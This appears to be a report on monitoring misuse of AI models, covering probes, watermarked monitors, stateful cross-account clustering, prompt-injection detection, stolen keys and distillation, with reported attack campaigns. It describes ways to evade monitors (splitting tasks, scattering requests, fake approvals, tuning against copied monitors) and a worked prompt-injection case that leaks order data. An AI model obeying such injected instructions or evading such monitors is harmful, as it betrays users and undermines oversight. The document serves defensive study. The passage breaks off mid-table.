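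The policy in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) always allows purely defensive work, such as writing a patch, and always forbids purely malicious work, such as stealing login details. For techniques used in both attack and defense, such as scanning a network, the decision depends on the purpose.

Kramár and colleagues at Google found that on ordinary short prompts, the false positive rate was 0.3% for Flash and 0.7% for the selected probe. On harmless security questions that experts had chosen for their resemblance to attacks, the rates rose to 14% for Flash and 6.7% for the probe. Security staff and students are therefore the people most likely to trigger a false alarm, though the provider presumably wants to support their work. When choosing thresholds, the researchers were far more willing to accept these errors than false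 alarms on ordinary traffic.

A user's purpose may also become clear only after several messages. In test conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious, the selected probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Scoring conversations one at a time works poorly when a user splits the work among several accounts, because each conversation then contains even less evidence.

### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

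Google's researchers gave each prompt a single label, which is too coarse for an agent that works for hours. A user might make a harmful request, receive a refusal, and go back to ordinary work, and an operator would want the alert to cover only the request. Alfano and colleagues at the AI developer Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe to make this distinction on the company's model Beam.

The team had a language model divide recorded sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The model then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If it was unsure and the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabelled. The process produced more than a million labelled chunks for training the probe, Iris. Iris reads one layer of Beam and keeps a running memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token, so its score also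 reflects earlier messages. Similar probes that the team trained with one label per session were slightly better at recognising sessions that contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm within them.

The team set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. At that setting, Iris detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, detected 72.7%. The two were nearly equal on whole sessions, with Iris flagging 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 flagging 92.6%. Iris was therefore mainly better at locating the harm within a session. With a stricter limit of 1%, Iris also led on whole sessions, flagging 80.2% of the harmful ones compared with 64.9% for Kimi K3.

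The comparison favours Iris in that the same labelling process supplied its training data and the correct answers for the test, while Kimi K3 worked from a written policy and had one call per chunk. On 1,750 single requests from CyberSecEval, a public test, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 5.7%. Kimi K3 caught 75.5% with a false positive rate of 2.9%, a trade-off many operators would prefer.

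The timing of alerts also matters if the operator wants to stop an agent before it acts. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, Iris gave its first alert before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586, and after it in 795, when the agent might already have done some damage. It gave no alert in the other 168.

#### What the test sessions leave unknown

An automated red teamer produced about a third of the test sessions. This is a language-model agent that receives a harmful goal, tries to get the model under test to carry it out, and changes its approach when it meets a refusal. About half of the sessions came from deployment data, and the security company Gray Swan and another supplier, Handshake, provided the rest. Results at the 5% setting differed by source:

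| Source | Sessions | Harmful sessions detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated red teaming | 2,145 | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 3,277 | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 431 | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 429 | 98.1% | 9.6% |

Iris did better on the red teamer's sessions than on deployment data, and the gap widened at the 1% setting, where detection was 92.1% on the red teamer's sessions and 72.7% on deployment data. The same red teamer had generated part of the training data, so Iris had probably learned to recognize some of its habits. In some of the red teamer's sessions, a language model had made up the results of the agent's tool calls. Good results on these sessions therefore don't show how well Iris would detect a person with different habits working on real machines.

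The deployment data are more realistic, but about 45% of those sessions contain harm, so they are very unlikely to be a random sample of use. The test therefore can't measure Iris's precision in normal service, where misuse is much rarer. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, Iris flagged 0.56%, a low rate that could still produce many false alarms on a busy service.

The labels are also uncertain, because a language model made them. When the researchers read some of the chunks from harmful sessions that Iris had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful. Some of the recorded false positives are therefore probably correct detections. Missed attacks are harder to find, because if the labelling model and Iris both miss a kind of attack, the test counts Iris's result as correct.

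#### Replayed attacks and the cost of running Iris

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had got past Beam's own safeguards in 8.27% of its attempts. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with Iris running. Blocking every attack that Iris flagged by the end of the response would have cut the success rate to 0.56% of the original attempts. However, Shade had received no feedback from Iris, so it could not adapt to it. Even among these recorded attacks, Iris missed at least one success for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, and an attacker needs only one. Without Iris, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the goals.

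Running Iris on its own graphics processor reduced Beam's total output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. This added a fifth processor to the four Beam was using, so output per processor fell by about 20%. When Iris shared one of the four instead, total output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe needs little arithmetic, but users still have to wait for its scores.

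### Attackers who can copy the monitor

Some text monitors are free to download. An attacker can run a copy privately and try different wordings until one passes, so the provider sees only the wording that worked. A probe on an open-weight model has a similar weakness, because an attacker can train another probe that behaves much like the provider's.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to solve this with a secret key. The provider uses the key to choose a random direction w among the model's activations. It then trains the model further, so that its activations h point towards w when a reply breaks the policy and away from w when it doesn't. A penalty in the training discourages other changes to the model's behaviour. To check a reply, the provider computes the cosine similarity at each token,

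c = (h·w) / (|h| × |w|),

which is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It averages these values over the reply, giving later tokens more weight, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can practise only against a copy with a different key.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, at a false positive rate of 1%. They tuned an automated attack against a stand-in for each monitor, then used the resulting attacks on the real monitor. Among the attacks that drew a harmful reply, 37% evaded the watermark, compared with 79% to 93% for two text monitors and an ordinary probe.

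The 37% figure overstates the watermark's strength. When the researchers ran the same kind of attack without tuning it against any monitor, 68% of attacks evaded the watermark, so an attacker who knew this would skip the tuning. If attackers use the more effective version against each monitor, the watermark still performs best, with 68% of attacks evading it compared with 88% to 93% for the others.

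Because the method changes the model itself, it can also make the model slightly less capable. Scores fell on six of seven standard tests, with the largest drop, 2.2 percentage points, in programming. But the method also lets a provider give each policy its own secret direction and learn which policy a reply has broken. In a test with 20 invented secrets, it identified the disclosed secret 80% of the time.

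All of these results assume that the attacker can't find out whether the real monitor has flagged a reply. This assumption is realistic if the provider records alerts silently and reviews them later. If the provider blocks flagged replies at once, the attacker learns from each block which wording to abandon.

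## Finding misuse spread over many requests and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can only use the evidence in that conversation. If someone splits a harmful task across several conversations, and each part looks like something thousands of honest people ask, even an excellent monitor will miss it. Lowering the monitor's threshold enough to flag those parts would flag the honest people too.

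Weak evidence can become strong when enough of it comes from one source. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, and such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain question. A user who asks it still has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an attacker. Each additional question of this kind doubles the odds again, so the chance is about 9% after ten different questions and about 77% after fifteen. This calculation treats each question as independent evidence, which is generous, because an honest security tester might ask all fifteen. It also assumes that the monitor can link the questions to one user. If each appears to come from a different user because the attacker has fifteen accounts, the estimate for each account is only about 1 in 5,000.

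### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used the coding assistant Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, and broke into a handful of them. The group's own software split each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and because the software kept track of the whole attack, an instance could do its task without being told its purpose. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

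Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because it went on for so long. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Metadata alone would be enough to detect activity at this speed. Anthropic concluded from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Over the next ten days, investigators used Claude to analyse the data, mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them.

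Anthropic has not explained how it joined the records from separate sessions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, note that the company also did not say how the group distributed its work among accounts. The case is good evidence that attackers divide tasks into parts that can look harmless, but weaker evidence about the use of many accounts, which may or may not have delayed detection.

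### The operation against fifty organisations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a similar operation against roughly fifty organisations. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had a lead agent divide reconnaissance and intrusion work among many subagents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. They took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

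Here too, Anthropic does not say how it connected the sessions, but it mentions that the team's parallel projects shared tools, infrastructure and campaign records. An investigator who finds an unusual server address or target list in one account can search the logs for other accounts that mention it. Shared details like these may have linked the sessions, though this is an inference.

Other cases in the report suggest how investigators connect accounts. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news. His program requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts every time. Anthropic has since built detectors for the operation's "behavioral signatures", and the fixed request format is an obvious candidate. In another case, investigators traced an account's logins to proxy servers shared with a group of accounts they had already banned. Some links came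 from outside Anthropic. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a user who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier abuse, and Anthropic then independently found a propaganda operation in Kenya.

The account with the shared proxies belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that treats each account as one person may therefore count one attacker as 29 users, or mistake a dozen customers for one suspicious user.

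Sometimes even a full conversation contains no sign of the harm. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any exchange. An investigator would have to know what the company told the apps' customers in order to recognise it.

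### Keeping a history for each account

A stateful monitor uses earlier activity when it scores a new request. The simplest kind keeps a history for each account, and Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark to test this kind. They needed questions that a weak model without safeguards couldn't answer and a stronger model would refuse. About 1% of their machine-written candidate questions qualified, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and some on hacking.

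When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the figure rose to 50.6%. The best jailbreak reached 18.7%. Some of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but the gap between splitting the questions and jailbreaking is large.

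The team then tried to detect the attack from single queries. They used Meta's text monitor, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to distinguish parts of the forbidden questions from parts of biology questions that models answer freely. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks (0.5 is no better than guessing). Training it on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

The next experiments scored users instead of single queries. One design gave the monitor only a user's latest queries, up to about 100, and it failed when an attacker asked enough harmless questions to push the harmful ones out of view. A better design kept the 30 most suspicious queries from the user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama-Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

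Harmless queries can weaken this design as well. If 20 of a user's 400 queries are harmful and the monitor that ranks them has an AUC of 0.76, about 91 of the 380 harmless queries (24%) score higher than an average harmful one. That harmful query would not make a list of the 30 most suspicious, although the highest-scoring of the 20 might. Brown and colleagues found that diluting the harmful queries could significantly raise the false positive rate of every classifier they tried. They concluded that divided attacks could still often get past such monitors.

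In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a record that harmless queries cannot dilute. They first tested nine models on two harmful goals, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, to measure how much attackers gain from splitting a task across separate sessions. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. Success averaged 18.7% when the whole task arrived in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were not meaningfully more vulnerable to divided tasks.

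The Magnet detector uses a list of components that experts have written for each known attack. For every session, it marks each component with a 1 if the user obtained it and a 0 if not. It then combines the user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component marked 1 in any session stays 1. For example, sessions marked 100 and 010 combine to 110, so the user has two of the three components. Repeated and harmless sessions don't change the result. The system flags a user who has collected a set fraction of any attack's components, whatever reasons the user gave for wanting them.

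The drawback is that such a record only grows, so a web developer who builds login pages and mailing tools will collect parts of a phishing kit through ordinary work. Magnet also can't recognise an attack that is missing from the experts' list.

Both designs need one person's activity to appear under one identifier. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes an attacker time and money, because each new account may need its own payment method and identity check. They add that frequent switching can look suspicious. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh show that a single person can still use many accounts. Isak and Dressman leave the problem of attackers who spread their work over several accounts to future research.

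### Grouping conversations afterwards

A provider can also link conversations by their content, regardless of who sent them. *Clio* (2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built to do this. A language model extracts a short description from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. An embedding model then turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.

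Clio groups the embeddings with k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of cluster centres, assigns every conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. A language model summarises each cluster, and analysts browse the clusters on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or safety score. A burst of nearly identical requests from many accounts would show up as a fast-growing cluster.

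Clio analyzes past conversations, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop a request as it arrives. Its privacy protections can also hide small operations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, explains that Clio removes clusters with few conversations or users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. At that threshold, analysts would not see a separate cluster of twelve related conversations. Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that Clio's developers had published no quantitative evaluation, so its recall for coordinated misuse is unknown.

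### Grouping conversations as they arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that groups requests from all accounts in real time. For each new request, it takes five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary text monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, e.
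3. **Assign.** The system multiplies e by the centre c of each existing cluster, number by number, and adds up the results. The request joins the cluster with the highest total, e·c, and moves its centre slightly. If even the highest total is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster.
4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates and with the highest scores first. The system adds up the k highest scores.
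5. **Escalate.** If that sum passes a threshold, and at least k earlier requests have passed a minimum score of their own, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the new one. The same happens if the new request has a high score that isn't quite high enough for an outright refusal.

Suppose a new request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a suspicion score of 0.30. Cluster A has its centre at (0.8, 0.6), so e·c = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Cluster B has its centre at (1, 0), which gives 0.60. The threshold for joining a cluster is 0.9, so the request joins A. Three other accounts have sent requests to A that scored 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. If k is 3, the minimum score is 0.35 and the threshold for the sum is 1.2, the case goes to the language model because these three scores total 1.35. An ordinary monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would have passed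 all four requests.

The language model is instructed to give more weight to related attack steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session. It is also instructed not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software flaws.

This design depends on the parts of an attack being similar, for instance because they concern the same target. Legitimate requests can be similar for the same reason. On the day a company announces a serious flaw in its software, thousands of administrators may ask how to find affected machines, and their mildly suspicious questions could fill a cluster within hours. The language model would then have to distinguish a coordinated attack from many administrators responding to the same announcement.

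### Why cluster centres save time

Comparing a new request with every stored one takes about d × N multiplications, where N is the number of stored requests and d is how many numbers each embedding contains. Comparing it with M cluster centres instead takes only d × M. With a million stored requests, 2,000 clusters and 1,000 numbers per embedding, this reduces the work from a billion multiplications to two million. Regrouping all the requests whenever a new one arrives would take far more computation, because the number of multiplications grows with d × N², or 10¹⁵ in this example.

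Brown and colleagues write the full cost of a request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q × C.

The first term covers the ordinary monitor's score, and the O notation leaves out constant factors. The second covers the comparison with the centres and the sorting of the results. C is the computation needed to run the language model that reads across accounts, and q is 1 if the request goes to that model and 0 otherwise. The method is practical only if q is nearly always 0.

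In the team's tests, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor. The remaining 1% or so took longer because they had to wait for the second language model. For a provider with 10 million requests a day, that would be around 100,000 slow requests.

The clusters also have to store text from earlier conversations, which conflicts with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detecting the most sophisticated misuse requires keeping data long enough to compare it across time and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic began a public beta of an arrangement in which the customer holds the text, much like the one OpenAI has been testing.

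### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack in which a supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, gave disguised parts of hacking exercises to separate instances of GPT-5.2. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37% with this help. The researchers hid the attacks among harmless conversations from public collections of coding and web tasks, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The ordinary and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

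| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |

The ranges in the first row come from several threshold settings. Recall here is the share of campaigns detected, and a campaign counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even a late one.

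Recall is lower in the bottom half of the table partly because the thresholds are stricter. An ordinary monitor scores every conversation alone, so extra harmless traffic can't make it miss an attack it would otherwise catch. Its fall in recall from 75% to 55% must come mostly from the lower false positive rate. Extra traffic can directly lower the stateful monitor's recall by filling its clusters with unrelated requests. Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage shrinks when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic, but the settings in the table differ too much to show the size of this effect.

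With looser thresholds and 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor was also faster, needing 25.4 harmful steps on the team's measure of time to detection, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Catching an attack about 12 steps earlier could matter a great deal if those steps include the break-in.

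The false positive rates are high for a real service. One of the simulated streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% means about 400 mistaken refusals. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, the same rate would produce about 1,470 mistaken refusals for every harmful conversation. A provider would need much stricter thresholds, and the published results don't show how much of the advantage would remain with them. The harmless conversations probably also include few from security professionals, whose work is the easiest to mistake for an attack.

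In a separate comparison, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, but caught the divided attack only about 20% of the time at modest false positive rates. This 20% is far below the 55% and 75% in the table, so how large the problem appears depends heavily on how the researchers set thresholds and counted detections.

The attack is also useful only to someone whose own model is weaker than the monitored one. When Brown and colleagues replaced the supervisor with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, it solved 90% of the ten exercises both alone and with disguised help from GPT-5.2. An attacker with GLM-5 would have had no reason to send these exercises to GPT-5.2, whose provider would have had nothing to detect.

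### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The attacks in the simulated traffic did not adapt to the clusters. To find out what a better-informed attacker could do, Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and they could erase the monitor's memory and start again.

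The testers found two main weaknesses. They could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters by changing names and vocabulary, so that no cluster filled up quickly enough for the attack to be detected. The developers responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. The second weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious requests.

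Some testers inserted fake approvals and fake monitor verdicts into their requests to deceive the language model that reads across accounts. The system caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within a single conversation. The developers kept changing the monitor during the exercise, so these figures don't measure the final version.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to do. People looking for a wording that works tend to try variants of the same text, often under new user names, and the variants end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material from other sessions accumulated. Within a single conversation, the rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

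Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete part of the work. A provider using the monitor would presumably keep its scores and clusters secret, which would make this harder, but the attacker could still learn from each refusal and try again from a new account.

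## Signs of prompt injection, stolen credentials and model copying

The monitors described so far mostly look for people who want something harmful from a model, but an attack on the AI system itself may contain no harmful request. A thief can use a stolen key to write school essays, and a company that copies a model may ask it only for ordinary programming help. To detect these attacks, the operator has to look at other fields in the log.

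| | Prompt injection | Stolen account or key | Model copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Control of an agent's tools and data | Use of a model at someone else's expense and in their name | Replies for training another model |
| What changes in the log | Tool calls and their arguments | Volume, hours, network address, model | Number of accounts, payment details, similarity of prompts |
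| How a monitor detects it | Traces the call to a retrieved document | Compares use with the customer's past | Compares accounts with one another |
| What looks the same | An agent that changes its plan for a good reason | A sale, a new office, a new product | A large customer, a benchmark, a class of students |

### A tool call the customer never asked for

Suppose the furniture shop gives its support assistant an e-mail tool for sending return labels. A customer asks how to oil an oak table. The assistant searches the help pages and retrieves the manufacturer's care guide. Somebody has added an instruction to the guide for AI assistants to e-mail details of the reader's last order to an outside address. The assistant looks up the order, sends the e-mail, and then explains how to oil the table.

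The customer's message and the assistant's reply both look normal, but the tool records contain an order lookup and an e-mail, neither of which is necessary to answer a question about oil. There are also two extra model calls, and the shop has never written to the e-mail's recipient before.

If the shop raised an alert whenever a tool call followed a retrieved document and the customer hadn't asked for the call, it would get many false alarms, since agents are useful partly because they take steps nobody spelled out. For example, if a customer asks whether she can still return a chair, the assistant has to read the returns policy, find that the deadline depends on the delivery date, and look up her order, which would trigger the alert.

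### Linking the document to the call

A flat log lists events in order without connecting them, so it doesn't contain enough information to tell the two cases apart. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, gives an example similar to the shop's. A flat log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later called an e-mail tool, but not whether the recipient, subject or body came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

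Compare the attack with a customer who asks about oiling her table and also wants her last order sent to her accountant. Both sessions contain a care guide, a lookup and an e-mail to an unfamiliar address. They differ only in where the recipient came from:

| Part of the e-mail | Accountant | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Customer's message | Care guide, version 4 |
| Body | Order lookup | Order lookup |

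If the log includes these origins, the shop can catch the attack by flagging any e-mail whose recipient's address came from a retrieved document. This rule would also flag some innocent e-mails, such as one a customer asks the assistant to send to the manufacturer, whose address is in the guide.

The application can sometimes find where the recipient's address came from by searching for it in the customer's message and in each document. This fails if the model assembled the address from several pieces. The application can also ask the agent to name its sources, but a hijacked agent's answer is unreliable. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that reviews risky tool calls, the instructions to the reviewing model warn that agents sometimes follow an instruction in a document and then claim that the value came from the user. The reviewing model therefore also receives documents that the agent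 retrieved but did not cite, marked as uncited. If the shop logged only the cited sources, it could lose the evidence of such an attack.

### Checking the call before it runs

*ActGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that uses these connections to check each tool call before the agent carries it out. It first predicts which tools the agent would plausibly use next. After a question about oil, that might be another search of the help pages. If the agent chooses something else, such as e-mail, ActGuard searches the earlier tool results for passages that support this choice more strongly than the expected one, such as the line added to the care guide. It then sends the passage and the text around it to a verifier, along with the customer's request and the session history. If the verifier confirms an injection, ActGuard can remove the passage and leave the rest of the guide for the agent to use.

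The list of plausible tools is only a reference, so the agent may use tools that are not on it. In the chair example, the returns policy would also support an unexpected lookup, and the verifier would have to recognise that the policy states a deadline and contains no instructions for the assistant.

*AgentWatcher* (2026) relies on written rules instead. A language model receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the agent's response, and looks for signs of injection such as requests for extra work, unrelated questions, directions to an outside website, or phrases that call special attention to some information. If it finds an injection, it quotes the offending instruction so that a person can easily check the alert. However, legitimate help pages also link to couriers' websites and begin paragraphs with "Attention", so the shop might get false alarms from its own pages.

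*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a simpler test. The application gives the retrieved text to a model and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it doesn't, the application treats the text as safe. This test would probably catch the altered care guide. But it would miss an injection that only changes the reply, for example by giving customers a false telephone number for the shop, because that triggers no tool call.

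The shop can also make injections easier to detect by limiting the model's tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a gateway outside the model allow only the tools the current task requires, and that the operator audit tool requests. For a question about oil, the gateway would block the e-mail. This refusal would be a better alert than the unusual e-mail in the earlier example, because the shop has already decided that the task doesn't need e-mail. The shop can estimate any monitor's recall by planting harmless test instructions in copies of its help pages and counting how many the monitor flags.

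### An injection that gave away keys

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a successful prompt injection against a company that sells AI services. The attackers were Russian-speaking criminals who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. They placed malicious instructions in the company's evaluation sandbox, a separate environment for automated tests, and obtained the credentials it held, including the keys the company used to access several AI providers.

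The attackers then tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. They wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude but never got it. Anthropic does not say how the first company discovered the theft. A company knows its own keys, so a fairly simple rule that searches an agent's outgoing text and tool arguments for them might have helped. The attackers could evade an exact search by having the agent disguise the keys, but judging by the repeated attacks, they seem to have changed their approach only slightly between targets.

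As soon as the attackers had the victim's keys, they used them instead of their own to continue their intrusions. From then on, the provider's logs attributed the attacks to the victim.

### A baseline for a stolen key

According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen API key, run a model at the owner's expense, and use the key as cover. Many keys leak because customers leave them in public code or mobile apps. Malware on customers' computers steals others.

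A stolen key still works, so checking that it is valid doesn't reveal the theft. The operator can instead compare current use with a baseline of the customer's normal use. Useful fields to compare are the number of calls, the time of day, the network address or country, and the models called.

Suppose the furniture shop's key makes an average of 150 calls an hour over the whole day, with a standard deviation of 80 (a measure of how much the hours usually differ from the average). One night it makes 90 calls between 3 and 4 a.m. The usual deviation score is

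z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is the new value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Here z is (90 − 150) / 80 = −0.75, which looks like a quiet hour. But at that time of night the shop averages only 40 calls, with a standard deviation of 10. Against this baseline, z is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, which is very unusual. The operator therefore needs separate baselines for different hours, and probably for weekends.

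Networks and models have no average, but the operator can score how rare they are:

r = −log₁₀((n + 1) / (N + 1)),

where N is the number of past calls and n is how many of them used the same network or model. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when n is zero. If the shop has made 99,999 calls in the past month, a network it has never used scores 5. A large model that it used for 999 of those calls scores 2, and its usual network and model score about 0.

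Adding up the three scores gives:

| Night | Calls | Network | Model | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thief uses the key | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Winter sale | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shop moves to a new hosting company | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sale starts just after the move | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

With a threshold of 8, the operator catches the thief and ignores the sale or the move alone, but raises a false alarm when the sale and the move happen together. The total is not a probability, and the only reason to weight the three scores equally is simplicity. An operator with records of past thefts could choose better weights.

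The owner can often settle the question immediately, because she knows whether she has changed hosting companies. Under Anthropic's arrangement in which the customer keeps the text, automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen or leaked credentials and send any alerts directly to the customer. Anthropic says it monitors this traffic partly because stolen credentials are hard to spot.

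### How long thieves have used stolen keys

Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. He searched public software containers for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated among them so that his traffic would blend in with the owners'. He took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of them included people's political opinions.

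Rotating among stolen keys keeps the deviation score of each key low. If a thief adds 200 calls an hour to the shop's key at 3 a.m., the expected z is 20. If he spreads them over forty similar keys, each gets five extra calls an hour and its expected z rises by only 0.5. Each owner might still notice an unfamiliar network address, and the provider can also see one address using the keys of forty unrelated customers.

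Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and probe an identity service. In all of these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers without breaking into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic doesn't say when its monitors or the owners first noticed the misuse, so the three weeks could reflect slow detection or a slow response.

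If a thief uses stolen credentials for a long time, a baseline that updates itself also starts to count the thief's traffic as normal. Suppose a thief raises the shop's 3 a.m. traffic from 40 calls to 90 on half the nights in a 30-day window. The average becomes 65 and the standard deviation about 27, so another night with 90 calls is only 0.9 standard deviations above the average. The operator can reduce this problem by comparing the latest week with an older period that it has already checked, although the comparison becomes less useful as the shop's business changes.

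Credential theft may continue after the owner replaces a stolen key. Some criminals offered cheap access to AI models and tricked buyers into installing a program that collected their credentials. The program kept running, so it also collected the replacements. If the same unusual traffic returns soon after a reset, the investigator should suspect that the customer's computer is infected.

### Traces of model copying

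Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A company that ignores these terms needs many good replies, preferably with the model's reasoning included.

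The individual requests in a distillation attack can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

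A provider can detect model copying spread across several accounts by grouping similar prompts from different accounts, as a stateful monitor does, and then checking what else the accounts have in common. In traffic that it attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

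Systematic coverage of a topic is another clue. Suppose 300 accounts each send 100 programming problems from a public collection of 30,000. If the accounts belonged to unrelated people choosing at random, many would choose the same problems and together cover only about 63% of the collection. If they cover nearly all of it, somebody has probably divided the list among them.

This helps to distinguish a distillation campaign from a university class. Two hundred students might open accounts in the same week, connect from the same network and paste in the same prompt template, but their requests would overlap heavily because they would be asking the same homework questions. A company testing models on a public benchmark is harder to distinguish because it also works through a long list of questions once, but it has less reason to spread the work over hundreds of accounts.

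### The campaigns Anthropic reported in September 2026

In February, Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September report covers seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers. Anthropic gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---:|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
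| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
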